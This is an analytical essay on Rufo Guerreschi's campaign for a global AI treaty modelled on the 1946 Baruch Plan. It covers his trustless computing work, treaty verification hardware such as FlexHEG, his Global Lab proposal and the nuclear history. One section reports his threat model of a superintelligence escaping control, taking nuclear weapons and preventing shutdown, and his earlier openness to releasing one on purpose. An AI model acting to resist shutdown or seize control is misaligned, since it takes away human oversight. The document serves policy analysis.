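# Rufo Guerreschi's campaign for a global AI treaty modelled on the Baruch Plan

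## Guerreschi's digital rights work and trustless computing

Rufo Guerreschi is an Italian activist and entrepreneur who campaigns for a binding global treaty on artificial intelligence. He heads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a group of NGOs and advisors that he convened in 2024. He wants the United States and China to lead the treaty before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Without a treaty, he expects that either people will lose the ability to correct or stop an AI system, or an authoritarian power will capture the technology. His model is the Baruch Plan, the US proposal of 14 June 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority.

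Guerreschi came to AI late in his career. He spent the two decades before 2023 working first on online tools for democracy, and then on computers whose users would not have to trust anyone's claims about what the machines were doing. The computing work matters for the treaty because rivals who agree to limit AI need some way to check each other's data centres. Nearly all the evidence about these years comes from Guerreschi and his organisations, and the dates they give do not always agree.

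### From world citizenship to secure computing

The Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey* traces Guerreschi's activism to 2000, when he met Troy Davis and spent six months in New York as deputy director of Davis's small World Citizen Foundation. Davis's father Garry, a peace activist, had interrupted the UN General Assembly in Paris in 1948 to call for a world constituent assembly, a body of delegates with a mandate to draft a founding charter. Guerreschi writes that nearly all his work since has aimed to bring about such assemblies, and in 2023 he proposed one for AI.

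In between, he mostly ran technology ventures. After a year at 4thpass, a Seattle company that made an early mobile app store, he founded Participatory Technologies in 2004 to supply political organisations with open-source software for consulting their members. The Telematics Freedom Foundation followed in 2007, with a statute that obliged its founders to hand over control to the users of its platform once there were 10,000. He also ran Open Media Park, a planned technology park in Rome. According to his official biography, he raised the project's valuation from 3 million to 21 million euros.

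After that, Guerreschi worked mainly through the Trustless Computing Association ("the Association"), a nonprofit for secure computing. He has given both 2014 and 2015 as its founding year. The Association's *Governance* gives a third date, 2013, when the group registered in Italy as Open Media Cluster. It took its new name later, so the dates probably mark different events. It is also unclear when the startup TRUSTLESS.AI began. *Our Journey* dates it from 2019 to September 2023, but the Association's *Proposal for a Trustless Computing Cluster and Campus in Luxembourg*, written in 2017, describes a company already incorporated there and seeking $25 million from a sale of digital tokens. By the Association's account, the startup raised some private investment and used it for early designs and a prototype.

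### What users would have to be able to check

Trustless computing began with the problem that users cannot tell what software a server is running by reading its published code. Suppose a political party runs its internal votes on an open-source web platform. The Affero licence, a free-software licence written for software used over a network, obliges the operator to offer members the source code. But a member at home sees only the server's replies. The operator may have compiled a different version of the program, or left it unchanged and installed something underneath it that copies every password.

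Guerreschi's answer, which he dates to 2007 or 2008, was to control the room where the server is kept. In a CivicRoom (later "Seevik Room"), a jury-like group of five citizens, accountable to a nonprofit, oversees the room so that nobody can alter the server unobserved. The Telematics Freedom Foundation set up a demonstration in the centre of Rome. The Association later saw support for the idea in the "2-man rule" that the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) proposed for server rooms after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Both arrangements prevent an insider from acting alone, but the NSA's rule doesn't test whether lay citizens can do the job.

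Snowden's revelations also convinced Guerreschi that a guarded room was not enough. If an intelligence agency has weakened the processor or the random number generator, the machine is compromised even if five honest witnesses watch it run. The Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms* therefore extend the inspection requirement to every "critical" component, meaning one whose flaws the rest of the system cannot contain by isolating it. They assume an attacker who will spend tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars.

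The processor's maker must publish its full hardware design, firmware and microcode (the low-level instructions inside the chip), with no confidentiality agreement. The operating system should reuse proven open-source code, stripped to the minimum, since experts can review a small system far more thoroughly than a large one. The Association accepts that this means a slower device with fewer features.

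A factory may etch something other than the published design into a chip, just as a server may run something other than its published code. So five citizen-witnesses and about three trained technicians would monitor the critical phases of fabrication, even if only older foundries with simpler processes would let them in.

The server rooms have the most elaborate rules. Each provider needs three rooms in three different countries, at least one of which is outside the others' military or intelligence alliance. The provider splits the encryption keys among the rooms, so a government that seizes one room gets only a third of what it needs. Nobody can administer the machines remotely. Entry requires five randomly chosen citizens, a lawyer and two system administrators, and the citizens may demand a copy of all the code before and after each visit. In an extreme attempt at abuse, a qualified majority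 of the citizens can destroy the keys in that room, while the other rooms keep their copies.

Somebody has to write these rules and judge whether a provider keeps them, so the Association includes the standards body itself among the things to inspect. It planned an assembly of 75 to 85 members drawn from states, randomly selected citizens, former parliamentarians, scientists, user groups and technology firms. The vote shares on its website add up to 95 per cent, a sign of how provisional the design was. The Association calls this governance "the ultimate point of failure", and that seems right. The name "trustless" is misleading, since the scheme moves trust from suppliers to an institution. Five lay people can confirm who entered a room and whether the procedure was followed, but they depend on expert reviewers, and on the body that picks the reviewers, to tell them whether thousands of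 lines of code hide a deliberate flaw.

### The certification body

*Case for a Trustless Computing Certification Body* (Guerreschi and Dhawan, 2018) describes a body that would certify whole services, from the user's device to the server room, for resistance to hacking by states. The proposal excludes the most sensitive political voting. It also suggests that the same certification could cover the most critical control components of advanced AI systems.

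The Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* lists several partners for its 2015 and 2016 research proposals: the cryptography group at KU Leuven, the German AI research centre DFKI, the Brazilian chip designer Kryptus, and the bodies that certify IT security in Austria and Italy. The hardware was to be based on an open-design processor that Kryptus had built.

The Association launched the certification body in Geneva in 2021, "in its preliminary form". Its permanent governance would begin only when at least seven states had agreed to join. By October 2024 the Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body* reported nine interested states and three interested intergovernmental organisations, and asked founding partners for an average of 2 million Swiss francs each. The Association does not report that any state had paid or joined. It had built a proof of concept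 for a mobile device 2 millimetres thick, to be carried in a wallet or fixed to the back of an ordinary phone, and had designed much of the supply chain. It does not claim to have certified any service.

### Privacy and lawful access

Guerreschi took these ideas to specialists through a conference series, Free and Safe in Cyberspace, which opened in Brussels in September 2015. He moderated a panel there with the well-known computer security writer Bruce Schneier, the KU Leuven cryptographer Bart Preneel and Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement. The panel asked whether ordinary citizens could get affordable, user-friendly services with "constitutionally-meaningful levels of user-trustworthiness", and what investment and certification that would take (Schneier, 2015, *Panel at Free and Safe in Cyberspace 2015*). The conference also aimed to preserve public safety and the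 ability of police to investigate, according to its subtitle in *Free and Safe in Cyberspace*, a listing by the Dutch security network Security Delta.

By spring 2023 the Association had held eleven editions of the series, in cities including New York, Berlin, Geneva and Zurich, with more than 120 participants by its own count. The clearest results were the Association's own projects. Guerreschi and Dhawan presented their paper at the fifth edition, and the eighth centred on the certification body. Officials from six African, Asian and South American states attended the ninth and tenth, including three ambassadors to the UN in Geneva. The Association credits the series with building expert consensus, but the second aim conflicted with a different consensus.

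Most cryptographers oppose "exceptional access", a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted messages. Two months before the Brussels panel, Schneier and fourteen colleagues had published *Keys Under Doormats*, the best-known statement of the case. Its conclusion, which the Internet Society quoted in support, was that criminals and hostile states would use the same opening against the people whom the police want to protect. The danger also comes from inside. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, name two serious risks in existing schemes: operators may abuse their power, and thieves may steal the stored keys. (They went on to look for designs that would reduce unauthorised surveillance, so the field has not closed the question.)

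Guerreschi agrees with much of this. In the Trustless Computing Association's *Calls for lawful access mechanisms, the need for much better IT security* (2020), he called the Clipper Chip, the Clinton administration's 1993 device for government access, "conceptually ill-conceived". Criminals would have used foreign equipment, and researchers showed that they could hack the chip. He concluded that no mandate for access to current technology could bind international criminals without putting everyone else's privacy at unacceptable risk.

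He describes privacy and lawful access as a "both or neither" challenge, but only for systems built to the highest standard of security. Even without police requests, he argues, a usable service must be able to recover keys, because people die or forget their passwords, and it must guard the recovery process against its own staff. The citizens who control the guarded rooms used for recovery could also review court orders to check that the requests followed due process. A board of 15 senior legal experts would judge requests from foreign governments. Providers would have to offer this review to be certified, even where no law required it.

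Some digital rights groups called the result a backdoor. Guerreschi replied in *Trustless Computing, Lawful Access and “backdoors”* that states have already kept every ordinary device insecure to preserve their own access. He conceded that a recovery service open to court orders adds some risk, but thought the total risk to users would still be far lower than with anything else on the market.

That comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. A cryptographer can accept every safeguard in the scheme and still point out that the same device would be safer without stored keys. Guerreschi's argument needs a political premise, that governments would ban or sabotage any truly secure device that shut them out. The history he recounts makes this plausible, but he doesn't prove it, and one outline from the Trustless Computing Association itself included a class of service in which only the user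 would hold the keys.

In *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*, Schneier (2018) asked anyone proposing such a scheme to specify it fully and put it through a basic security analysis before others spend time debating it. Guerreschi's rules are unusually detailed about people and procedures, but the Association does not report holding the public trials it required. These were to run for three months, with elected officials and expert hackers as users, before any provider could offer recovery and access.

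### Carrying the idea over to AI

In March 2023 the Association changed its initial target market. It had planned to sell secure communications to governments and diplomats, but states had hesitated. Meanwhile AI was advancing fast, and Guerreschi saw a new use for the same approach. In June he launched the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which proposed three intergovernmental organisations. One was the certification body, now named the IT Security Agency, and another was a shared AI developer that he called the Global Lab.

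The agency would produce two kinds of what he later called "governance-support systems". Seevik Net would give diplomats of rival states a confidential channel for negotiating remotely. Seevik Controls would be the computers that supervise frontier AI by controlling access, monitoring security and compliance, and managing updates. The Association argued that opposing alliances could not have equal confidence in existing control systems, even military-grade ones. An inspector from one bloc who visits a data centre in another is in much the same position as the party member with the web platform, because he can read the code he is shown but needs to know what the machines actually run.

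The Association also wanted the agency to be neutral. It invited the United States, China and Israel to apply, but would hold their applications until it had received all three.

By then, other researchers were working on the problem of inspection by changing the chips themselves. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed additions to AI chips, known as FlexHEG, that would let a developer prove compliance with agreed rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund invited bids to build prototypes in its *Application Announcement* (2024), which also explained the mechanism. A secure processor beside the main chip would hold the rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run or a licence requirement for runs above a certain size. An interlock would force every instruction through that processor before the main chip could execute it. The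 parties to an agreement could change the rules only jointly, through cryptographically signed updates, and sensors would disable the chip if someone tried to open it.

On 14 October 2024, eight days after the fund's deadline, Guerreschi posted "Building Governance-Support Systems for Global AI Governance: TCA's Proposal for FlexHEG". The title and timing suggest he was applying for this money. If so, the application almost certainly failed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine grants, none to the Association. The largest, $1.23 million, went to the engineering firm Amodo Design. The fund notes that the list covers only "most" of its recommendations, but the nine grants add up to the round's full $4.1 million.

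The fund hoped that self-checking chips would remove the need for "even human inspections", whereas Guerreschi's design makes human witnesses central. The two approaches could still be combined, because a chip that enforces a treaty is only as trustworthy as the factory that made it, and Guerreschi's rules for watching fabrication address that weakness. The fund wanted attacks to be so costly per chip that nobody could repeat them across the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run uses, but it did not ask for a chip that no state could break.

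A treaty signed now could not rely on such hardware, because the chips already in data centres lack the mechanism. In 2024 the fund rated the components at levels 2 to 4 on the nine-level scale engineers use for a technology's maturity, and it hoped for prototypes at level 6 or 7 within a year of funding. In 2025 a presentation recorded in *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), still described FlexHEG as a "research concept".

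Cruder verification methods are more readily available. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that large-scale AI development needs big clusters of physical machines, which outsiders can monitor far more easily than data or algorithms. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment.

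The treaty Guerreschi wants is at the demanding end of that range, because it has to prevent superintelligence altogether. The closest detailed equivalent is the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, for a halt led by the United States and China. It would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training, but a chip that counts computations cannot detect new research ideas. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher acknowledged that benign AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work and that some of the verification methods may not be feasible.

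Guerreschi's emphasis has since moved from technology to political will. His Coalition now tells donors that compute governance and technical safety research will not matter unless the United States and China agree to a treaty. But a treaty also depends on compute governance, since neither government is likely to sign away a decisive technology on terms it cannot check.

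## The first AI plan, 2023 to mid-2024: a constituent assembly and a shared AI lab

### The danger as Guerreschi sees it

Guerreschi expects superintelligence to go badly whether or not its makers can control it. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* (2024), he argues that such a system could do the work of the best AI researchers and chip designers, so it would most likely start improving itself and set off an unstoppable chain of inventions. He calls the chance of keeping it under control "exceedingly low". If its makers did keep control, he expects the power to go to the leaders of their host state, or to part of that state's political and security elite.

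He thinks the race between states makes both outcomes more likely. He suggests that anyone running a national security agency in Washington or Beijing would push ahead even at the risk of a runaway system, because the rival might otherwise gain a huge military lead. On this view, competition among AI companies is part of a contest between two blocs of states, so an agreement among the companies could not end the race.

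Guerreschi's argument about concentrated power is stronger than his argument about loss of control, which relies mostly on how fast and clever the system would be. He also concedes that people helped by trustworthy narrow AI might build something with most of the benefits of superintelligence and keep control of it. He says that whether to call that superintelligence is largely a matter of terminology, so some of his pessimism comes from his definition.

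In 2024 Guerreschi was still open to releasing a superintelligence. He thought an uncontrolled system might have a lasting interest in looking after people, even if it took control of nuclear weapons and stopped anyone from switching it off. His prospectus for the Global Lab, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, would therefore let a global body decide, after wide consultation, to relax its safety requirements "or even intentionally unleash a Superintelligence". The body might do this because safety research had gone well, or because someone else was about to release something worse.

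By 2025 he had reversed the default. His Coalition wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with an exception only if there was strong evidence that it would be safe for humanity and also conscious and happy. There is no agreed test for consciousness or happiness in a machine, so the exception would be very hard to use. In 2026 Guerreschi described three possible outcomes, which were catastrophic loss of control, authoritarian capture and a proper treaty. He no longer included deliberate release. He also granted that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that turned into a dictatorship. He wrote that a treaty would be good only if it prevented superintelligence and grave misuse and also reduced the concentration of power.

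### An assembly that could start without the superpowers

Guerreschi presented the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative on 28 June 2023, at a UN event of the Community of Democracies, a group of about 40 states. He took encouragement from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said in March that his "platonic ideal" for governing AI was something like the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Most Western media seemed to think Altman disingenuous, but Guerreschi took him at his word. In *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), he proposed convening such an assembly.

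Guerreschi wanted an assembly so that no single country could veto the treaty. The Baruch Plan had failed when the great powers could not agree, and he blamed the need for unanimity for the weakness of climate and nuclear treaties since. In the *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024), he accepted that a treaty would eventually need the great powers, but said their approval should be "the end goal and not the starting-point".

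As few as seven diverse states would first meet in Geneva to agree a mandate and the rules for electing delegates, and would then invite the rest. The assembly would sit for two months and draft a charter by majority vote. In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, Guerreschi and the journalist Roberto Savio proposed that the charter become binding once 65 per cent of participating states had ratified it. The charter would bring the IT Security Agency and the Global Lab into one organisation with a safety agency, which would ban dangerous AI worldwide.

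A state's voting weight would depend mainly on its population and GDP. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative justified this weighting by citing the disparities in power between states and the three billion people who cannot read or lack internet access. The new organisation would have to ensure that nearly all its members' citizens were literate and had internet access by a fixed date, and GDP's weight would fall to zero over the same period. Citizens would directly elect 20 per cent of the delegates, and a lottery would pick another 5 per cent. Governments would presumably appoint the other three quarters.

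Phasing out the GDP weighting would shrink the United States' share of the vote but hardly change China's. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and about a quarter of its GDP, while China has roughly 17 per cent of each. If population and GDP counted equally at first and every state joined, the American share would start near 15 per cent and end at 4. Guerreschi offered both superpowers extra votes but described that advantage as temporary.

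He also proposed that either of the two could apply at any stage, but that the organisation would suspend the applicant's membership until the other joined. In the 2023 version he applied the same condition to the G7 and the G77, the large bloc of developing countries.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since a body with only one superpower in it would look like that superpower's project. It may also make little difference to the ban, because neither superpower would want to be bound while its rival was free. But it gives each a veto over the other's entry. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and has called for a new UN institution. At the 2026 AI summit in India, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," the newspaper Dawn reported. Under Guerreschi's rule, that refusal would keep China out even if it wanted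 to join. The other states could still found their organisation, but they couldn't use one superpower's membership to put pressure on the other.

### What happened at Annapolis and Philadelphia

Guerreschi usually says that two American states convened three more at Annapolis in 1786, which led to a constitution that was approved by a simple majority and ratified by nine states, then by all thirteen. The outline is right, but several details are inaccurate, and some of them matter for the comparison.

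Virginia, the most populous state, invited all the others to Annapolis. The "two states" may come from an earlier meeting between Virginia and Maryland in 1785. Delegates from only five states came to Annapolis, too few to proceed, so they called for a broader convention in Philadelphia. It sat for nearly four months in 1787, rather than two, and each state delegation had one vote, so weighted voting is Guerreschi's own addition. Specially elected conventions, rather than state legislatures, then ratified the text. Ratification required nine of the thirteen states, or 69 per cent, which is close to his 65.

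The part he most admires did happen. Congress had authorised the delegates only to revise the Articles of Confederation, and any amendment needed the consent of all thirteen state legislatures. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had approved it, so a single state could no longer block the rest.

It worked partly because of who the holdouts were. North Carolina joined in late 1789, and Rhode Island in May 1790, after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it. Rhode Island was tiny and its neighbours were all in the union. The thirteen states had also just fought a war together and already shared a Congress. In Guerreschi's plan, by contrast, the small and middling states go first, and the two holdouts have most of the world's AI computing power. A charter binds only those who ratify it, so a ban agreed by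 fifty other countries does not protect even them if the United States can build a superintelligence by itself.

His more recent precedent, the campaign for the International Criminal Court, has the same problem. It began with an NGO, the World Federalist Movement, and a small state, Trinidad and Tobago, and by his figures it gathered 1,600 NGOs and led to 124 member states. But the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out. The court can still try people for crimes committed on its members' territory, whereas a ban on superintelligence would have no comparable use without the countries able to build it.

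Guerreschi hoped to win over the superpowers with several arguments. He said that dangerous AI would spread more easily than nuclear weapons, so even the superpowers would need wide compliance, and that AI would create so much wealth that hoarding it would make less sense. He also cited a survey in which 77 per cent of US voters supported an international AI treaty, and asked how the United States could oppose a copy of its own founding. These are reasons why the superpowers might benefit from joining, but none of them would put a superpower at a disadvantage for staying out, which the Global Lab was meant to do.

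### The Global Lab

Guerreschi designed the Lab as a joint venture of states and technology firms. It was meant to lead the world in AI capability and safety, or at least share the lead. The participating states would govern it, and they and their citizens would receive the dividends. Private investors would hold non-voting shares. The first seven states and the first seven companies to join would get temporary financial and voting advantages.

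Most of the money would come from project finance, the usual way to fund a dam or a toll road. Lenders and investors put up the capital, and the project's income repays them. To make that income credible, states and companies would sign contracts in advance to license and buy the Lab's products. Guerreschi expected the Lab to be financially independent in three to four years. But a dam earns for decades after a single large outlay, while an AI developer has to buy new chips long before the old ones have paid for themselves. Guerreschi himself estimated that each year's bill would be several times the last.

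Existing AI companies would contribute staff, expertise and some of their intellectual property. In return, they would get a share of the revenue and permanent access to whatever the Lab built, and they could keep selling their own services within safety limits. Guerreschi made the case to them in *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition* (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they wanted to stay at the frontier, prevent accidents and misuse, and see AI governed democratically. He argued that competition prevented any of them from doing all of this alone.

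According to the same essay, the main obstacle is that the companies are bound by the national security interests of their host country. With American membership suspended, a US company would have been handing its technology to a consortium of foreign governments, which the US government would have been very unlikely to permit.

Guerreschi's plan relied on "mutual dependency" for leverage against the superpowers. In *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium* (2024), he took the idea from a former chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that is the world's leading maker of machines for printing advanced chips. No state controls the whole supply chain. ASML's machines depend on German firms such as Zeiss and Trumpf, and Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, with South Korea catching up. If those places joined, the superpowers would need the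 consortium as much as it needed them. Guerreschi compared the result to the balance of nuclear deterrence, and noted that it would last only as long as advanced AI needed enormous computing power.

This is probably the best idea in the plan, since it gives smaller states something that the superpowers cannot easily replace. But the European firms also rely on American suppliers, as he acknowledged, and the Netherlands has already restricted ASML's sales to China under US pressure. Including Taiwan would be another problem, because Beijing opposes its membership of any organisation made up of states, and China was supposed to join this one.

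The Lab might also have made the race worse by adding another competitor. It was to run a "sizeable research program on safe and beneficial superintelligence", because it might need to build one before others did. Guerreschi had criticised the existing labs for much the same reasoning. He could answer that the Lab, unlike a private company, was open to all and ready to merge with its rivals. But until they agreed to merge, the Lab would have given everyone another reason to hurry.

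In the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, Guerreschi described the organisation as a possible "singleton", a single decision-making body above all others in the world. It would define "safe AGI" by the level of catastrophic risk it was willing to accept, and it might keep exclusive control of the most capable systems. As safeguards, he proposed periodic constitutional conventions, checks and balances, and a rule that the organisation take only those powers that could not safely stay with states, communities or individuals. Someone who shares his fear of concentrated power could reasonably want stronger safeguards.

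### What the Lab would have cost

Guerreschi put the initial investment at $15 billion or more in 2024 and said it would have to grow fivefold to tenfold each year to keep the Lab at the frontier, unless much more efficient designs were developed. At that rate, the Lab would need $75 billion to $150 billion in 2025, $375 billion to $1.5 trillion in 2026, and $1.9 trillion to $15 trillion in 2027, by which time he hoped it might be covering its own costs.

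For comparison, Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' combined capital spending for 2025 at about $410 billion. At the low end of Guerreschi's range, the Lab would have needed almost a fifth of their spending in 2025 and half of it in 2026. At the high end, it would have needed twice their 2026 total. Those budgets also pay for much besides frontier AI.

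His growth rate was almost certainly too high. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projected that the leading training run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, or growth of about 2.4 times a year. It projected that the cost of the leading computing cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same period. These figures may be low, because the same memo puts OpenAI's Stargate project at over $100 billion a year. Still, they suggest that $15 billion was a respectable starting sum and that the growth rate made the plan impossible. Guerreschi seems to have kept that rate. By the winter of 2024–25, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI wanted a Lab "funded at several hundred billion dollars".

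Abecassis and colleagues also make the best case from outside the campaign that a lab without the superpowers could work. They want mid-sized economies to pool their chips, data and researchers, and they point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. But by their count, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 standard AI chips, and the rest of the G7 together had 79,000. They concede that mid-sized economies cannot match American or Chinese investment in the short term, and rely on cleverer designs and a narrower focus to make up the difference.

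Their aim also differs from Guerreschi's. They want their members to have AI that nobody can switch off from abroad. A lab slightly behind the frontier could provide that, but it would not give the superpowers a reason to accept a ban. No one has built even the modest version. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, still called on the G7 to launch such a partnership, beginning with a shared computing cluster for public-interest research.

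### The states and companies he approached

In his first timetable, Guerreschi planned an inaugural conference in Geneva on 20 and 21 March 2024, an agreement among states on the election rules by the end of that year, and the assembly in 2025.

The conference does not seem to have happened, but in March 2024 Guerreschi held talks in Geneva with the UN missions of four African and South American states, three of them represented by their ambassadors. He said the four states had a combined population of 120 million and a combined GDP of $1.4 trillion but did not name them, so outsiders cannot check what the states said. A regional organisation with more than 30 member states sent a formal letter of interest in April. He also reported talks with three of the top five AI labs, starting in December 2023, and later preliminary interest from two EU members. The named participants include none of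 the places he had singled out as holding the chip supply chain.

That April he published a frank assessment, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*. Seven states and three labs had shown some interest, but he had failed to bring any of them into the summit or the Initiative "except for one small state", which he did not name. He postponed the summit, by then planned for June, asking "how can you have a summit without states?" He was the only full-time member of staff and was unpaid. He concluded that he needed a new strategy, serious funding and a paid team before going on.

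Guerreschi went on without them. The Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) had 40 named supporters by 1 July, including Guerreschi, Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton, and Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister. No state signed, and membership carried no legal obligation. In the Lab's prospectus, written after the call opened, Guerreschi listed the talks with missions and labs among his achievements without mentioning that they had failed, and invited early investments of $50,000 to $300,000.

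On 12 June 2024 Guerreschi held a "pre-summit" to coincide with the G7 meeting in southern Italy. The two-hour hybrid event was run from the town of Manduria, according to The Millennium Project's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024). The Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit was held along the G7 Summit in Italy* lists among the speakers Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU AI Act, and Patrick Roberts, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation. Muhammadou Kah, The Gambia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, also took part, but he already sat on the Association's advisory board, so his presence is weak evidence that his government had joined the campaign.

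The full summit, now due in Geneva in November 2024, did not take place then. That winter the Coalition was still raising money for a "1st" summit in spring 2025, and Guerreschi's later lists of the campaign's activities include tours and roundtables but no Geneva summit. The one small state is the only government he has reported as joining the Initiative, and there is no sign that it signed an agreement.

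In July 2024 Guerreschi moved the Initiative's "core aims and methods" into a new body, as he wrote in the *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*. The new body kept the proposal for a constituent assembly. In January 2025, in *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, he still insisted that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, because other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had not helped write. A year later he told donors that "even if 100 nations sign a perfect treaty, it won't matter" unless the United States and China sign it too.

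## The 1946 Baruch Plan and the coalition named after it

Guerreschi named his coalition after the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, when no other country had atomic bombs. He cites the plan as evidence that a great power can offer to give up its most dangerous technology, and as a lesson in how not to negotiate a treaty. The history supports the first claim better than the second.

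### What Baruch proposed

In January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to eliminate atomic weapons and how to protect states that kept the rules from states that broke them. The US State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and the committee asked a board of consultants to draft a policy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, was its leading scientist. In March the board finished what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

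The consultants doubted that inspection alone could work. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to guess the owner's intentions. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant with a military use. States could continue safe work under licence. Anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants over several countries, so that no side would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil.

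Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what the episode can teach about AI, describes his changes as more hawkish and friendlier to business. For example, he left more of the mining and refining to private companies. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment for violations. Baruch wanted punishment that was "immediate, swift, and sure".

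Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could penalise a state only if all five great powers agreed. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed removing this veto only for atomic violations. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving little time for debate.

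Under the plan, the United States would have stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its remaining know-how only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to accept a survey of its resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process without losing much.

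### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Since the Soviet Union had no bombs, only the United States would have disarmed. In *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, Guerreschi calls the Soviet proposal "similar" to Baruch's. The proposals shared a goal, but each government asked the other to take the first risk.

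The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. In October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose the whole idea of verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, according to his papers, which the historian David Holloway cites in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But these bodies would have been part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

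At the end of December the Commission adopted a report that included Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but that had only eleven members, not twelve. Holloway correctly places it in the Commission.) The plan still needed the Security Council's approval. The talks dragged on, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the Commission's reports.

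### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and the US and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946. By the middle of that year, about when Baruch gave his speech, the US administration had lost any hope it had in international control, and both governments were negotiating for propaganda.

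Some scholars put more weight on the plan's unfairness. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The plan's sequence gave the Soviets good reason to think so, and even after full disarmament, the United States would have had the only scientists who had built a bomb.

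Holloway emphasises that Stalin wanted a bomb of his own. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Soviet spies had also stolen much of the know-how that Baruch was offering to share later, so the offer was worth less to Stalin than it seemed. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

A better sequence of steps might have saved the plan if the problem was unfairness, but no draft could have if Stalin was going to build the bomb anyway. The Soviet evidence suggests that he was, but it is not conclusive. Gromyko was speaking long afterwards, and Zaidi and Dafoe point out that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

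### Guerreschi's reading of it

In his June 2024 keynote, Guerreschi said the plan would have amounted to "a federal and democratic world government", led by a council of eleven states without vetoes. Baruch's speech described something narrower. The Authority would have interfered as little as possible with national economies and hired its staff for their competence. Baruch did not say who would sit on its governing board or how they would vote, and he proposed no elections. Guerreschi also presents the eventual control of biological and chemical weapons as part of the plan, whereas Baruch only hoped that success in controlling the bomb might lead to it. An international body that could run plants and inspect sites in any country would still have been an extraordinary limit on sovereignty.

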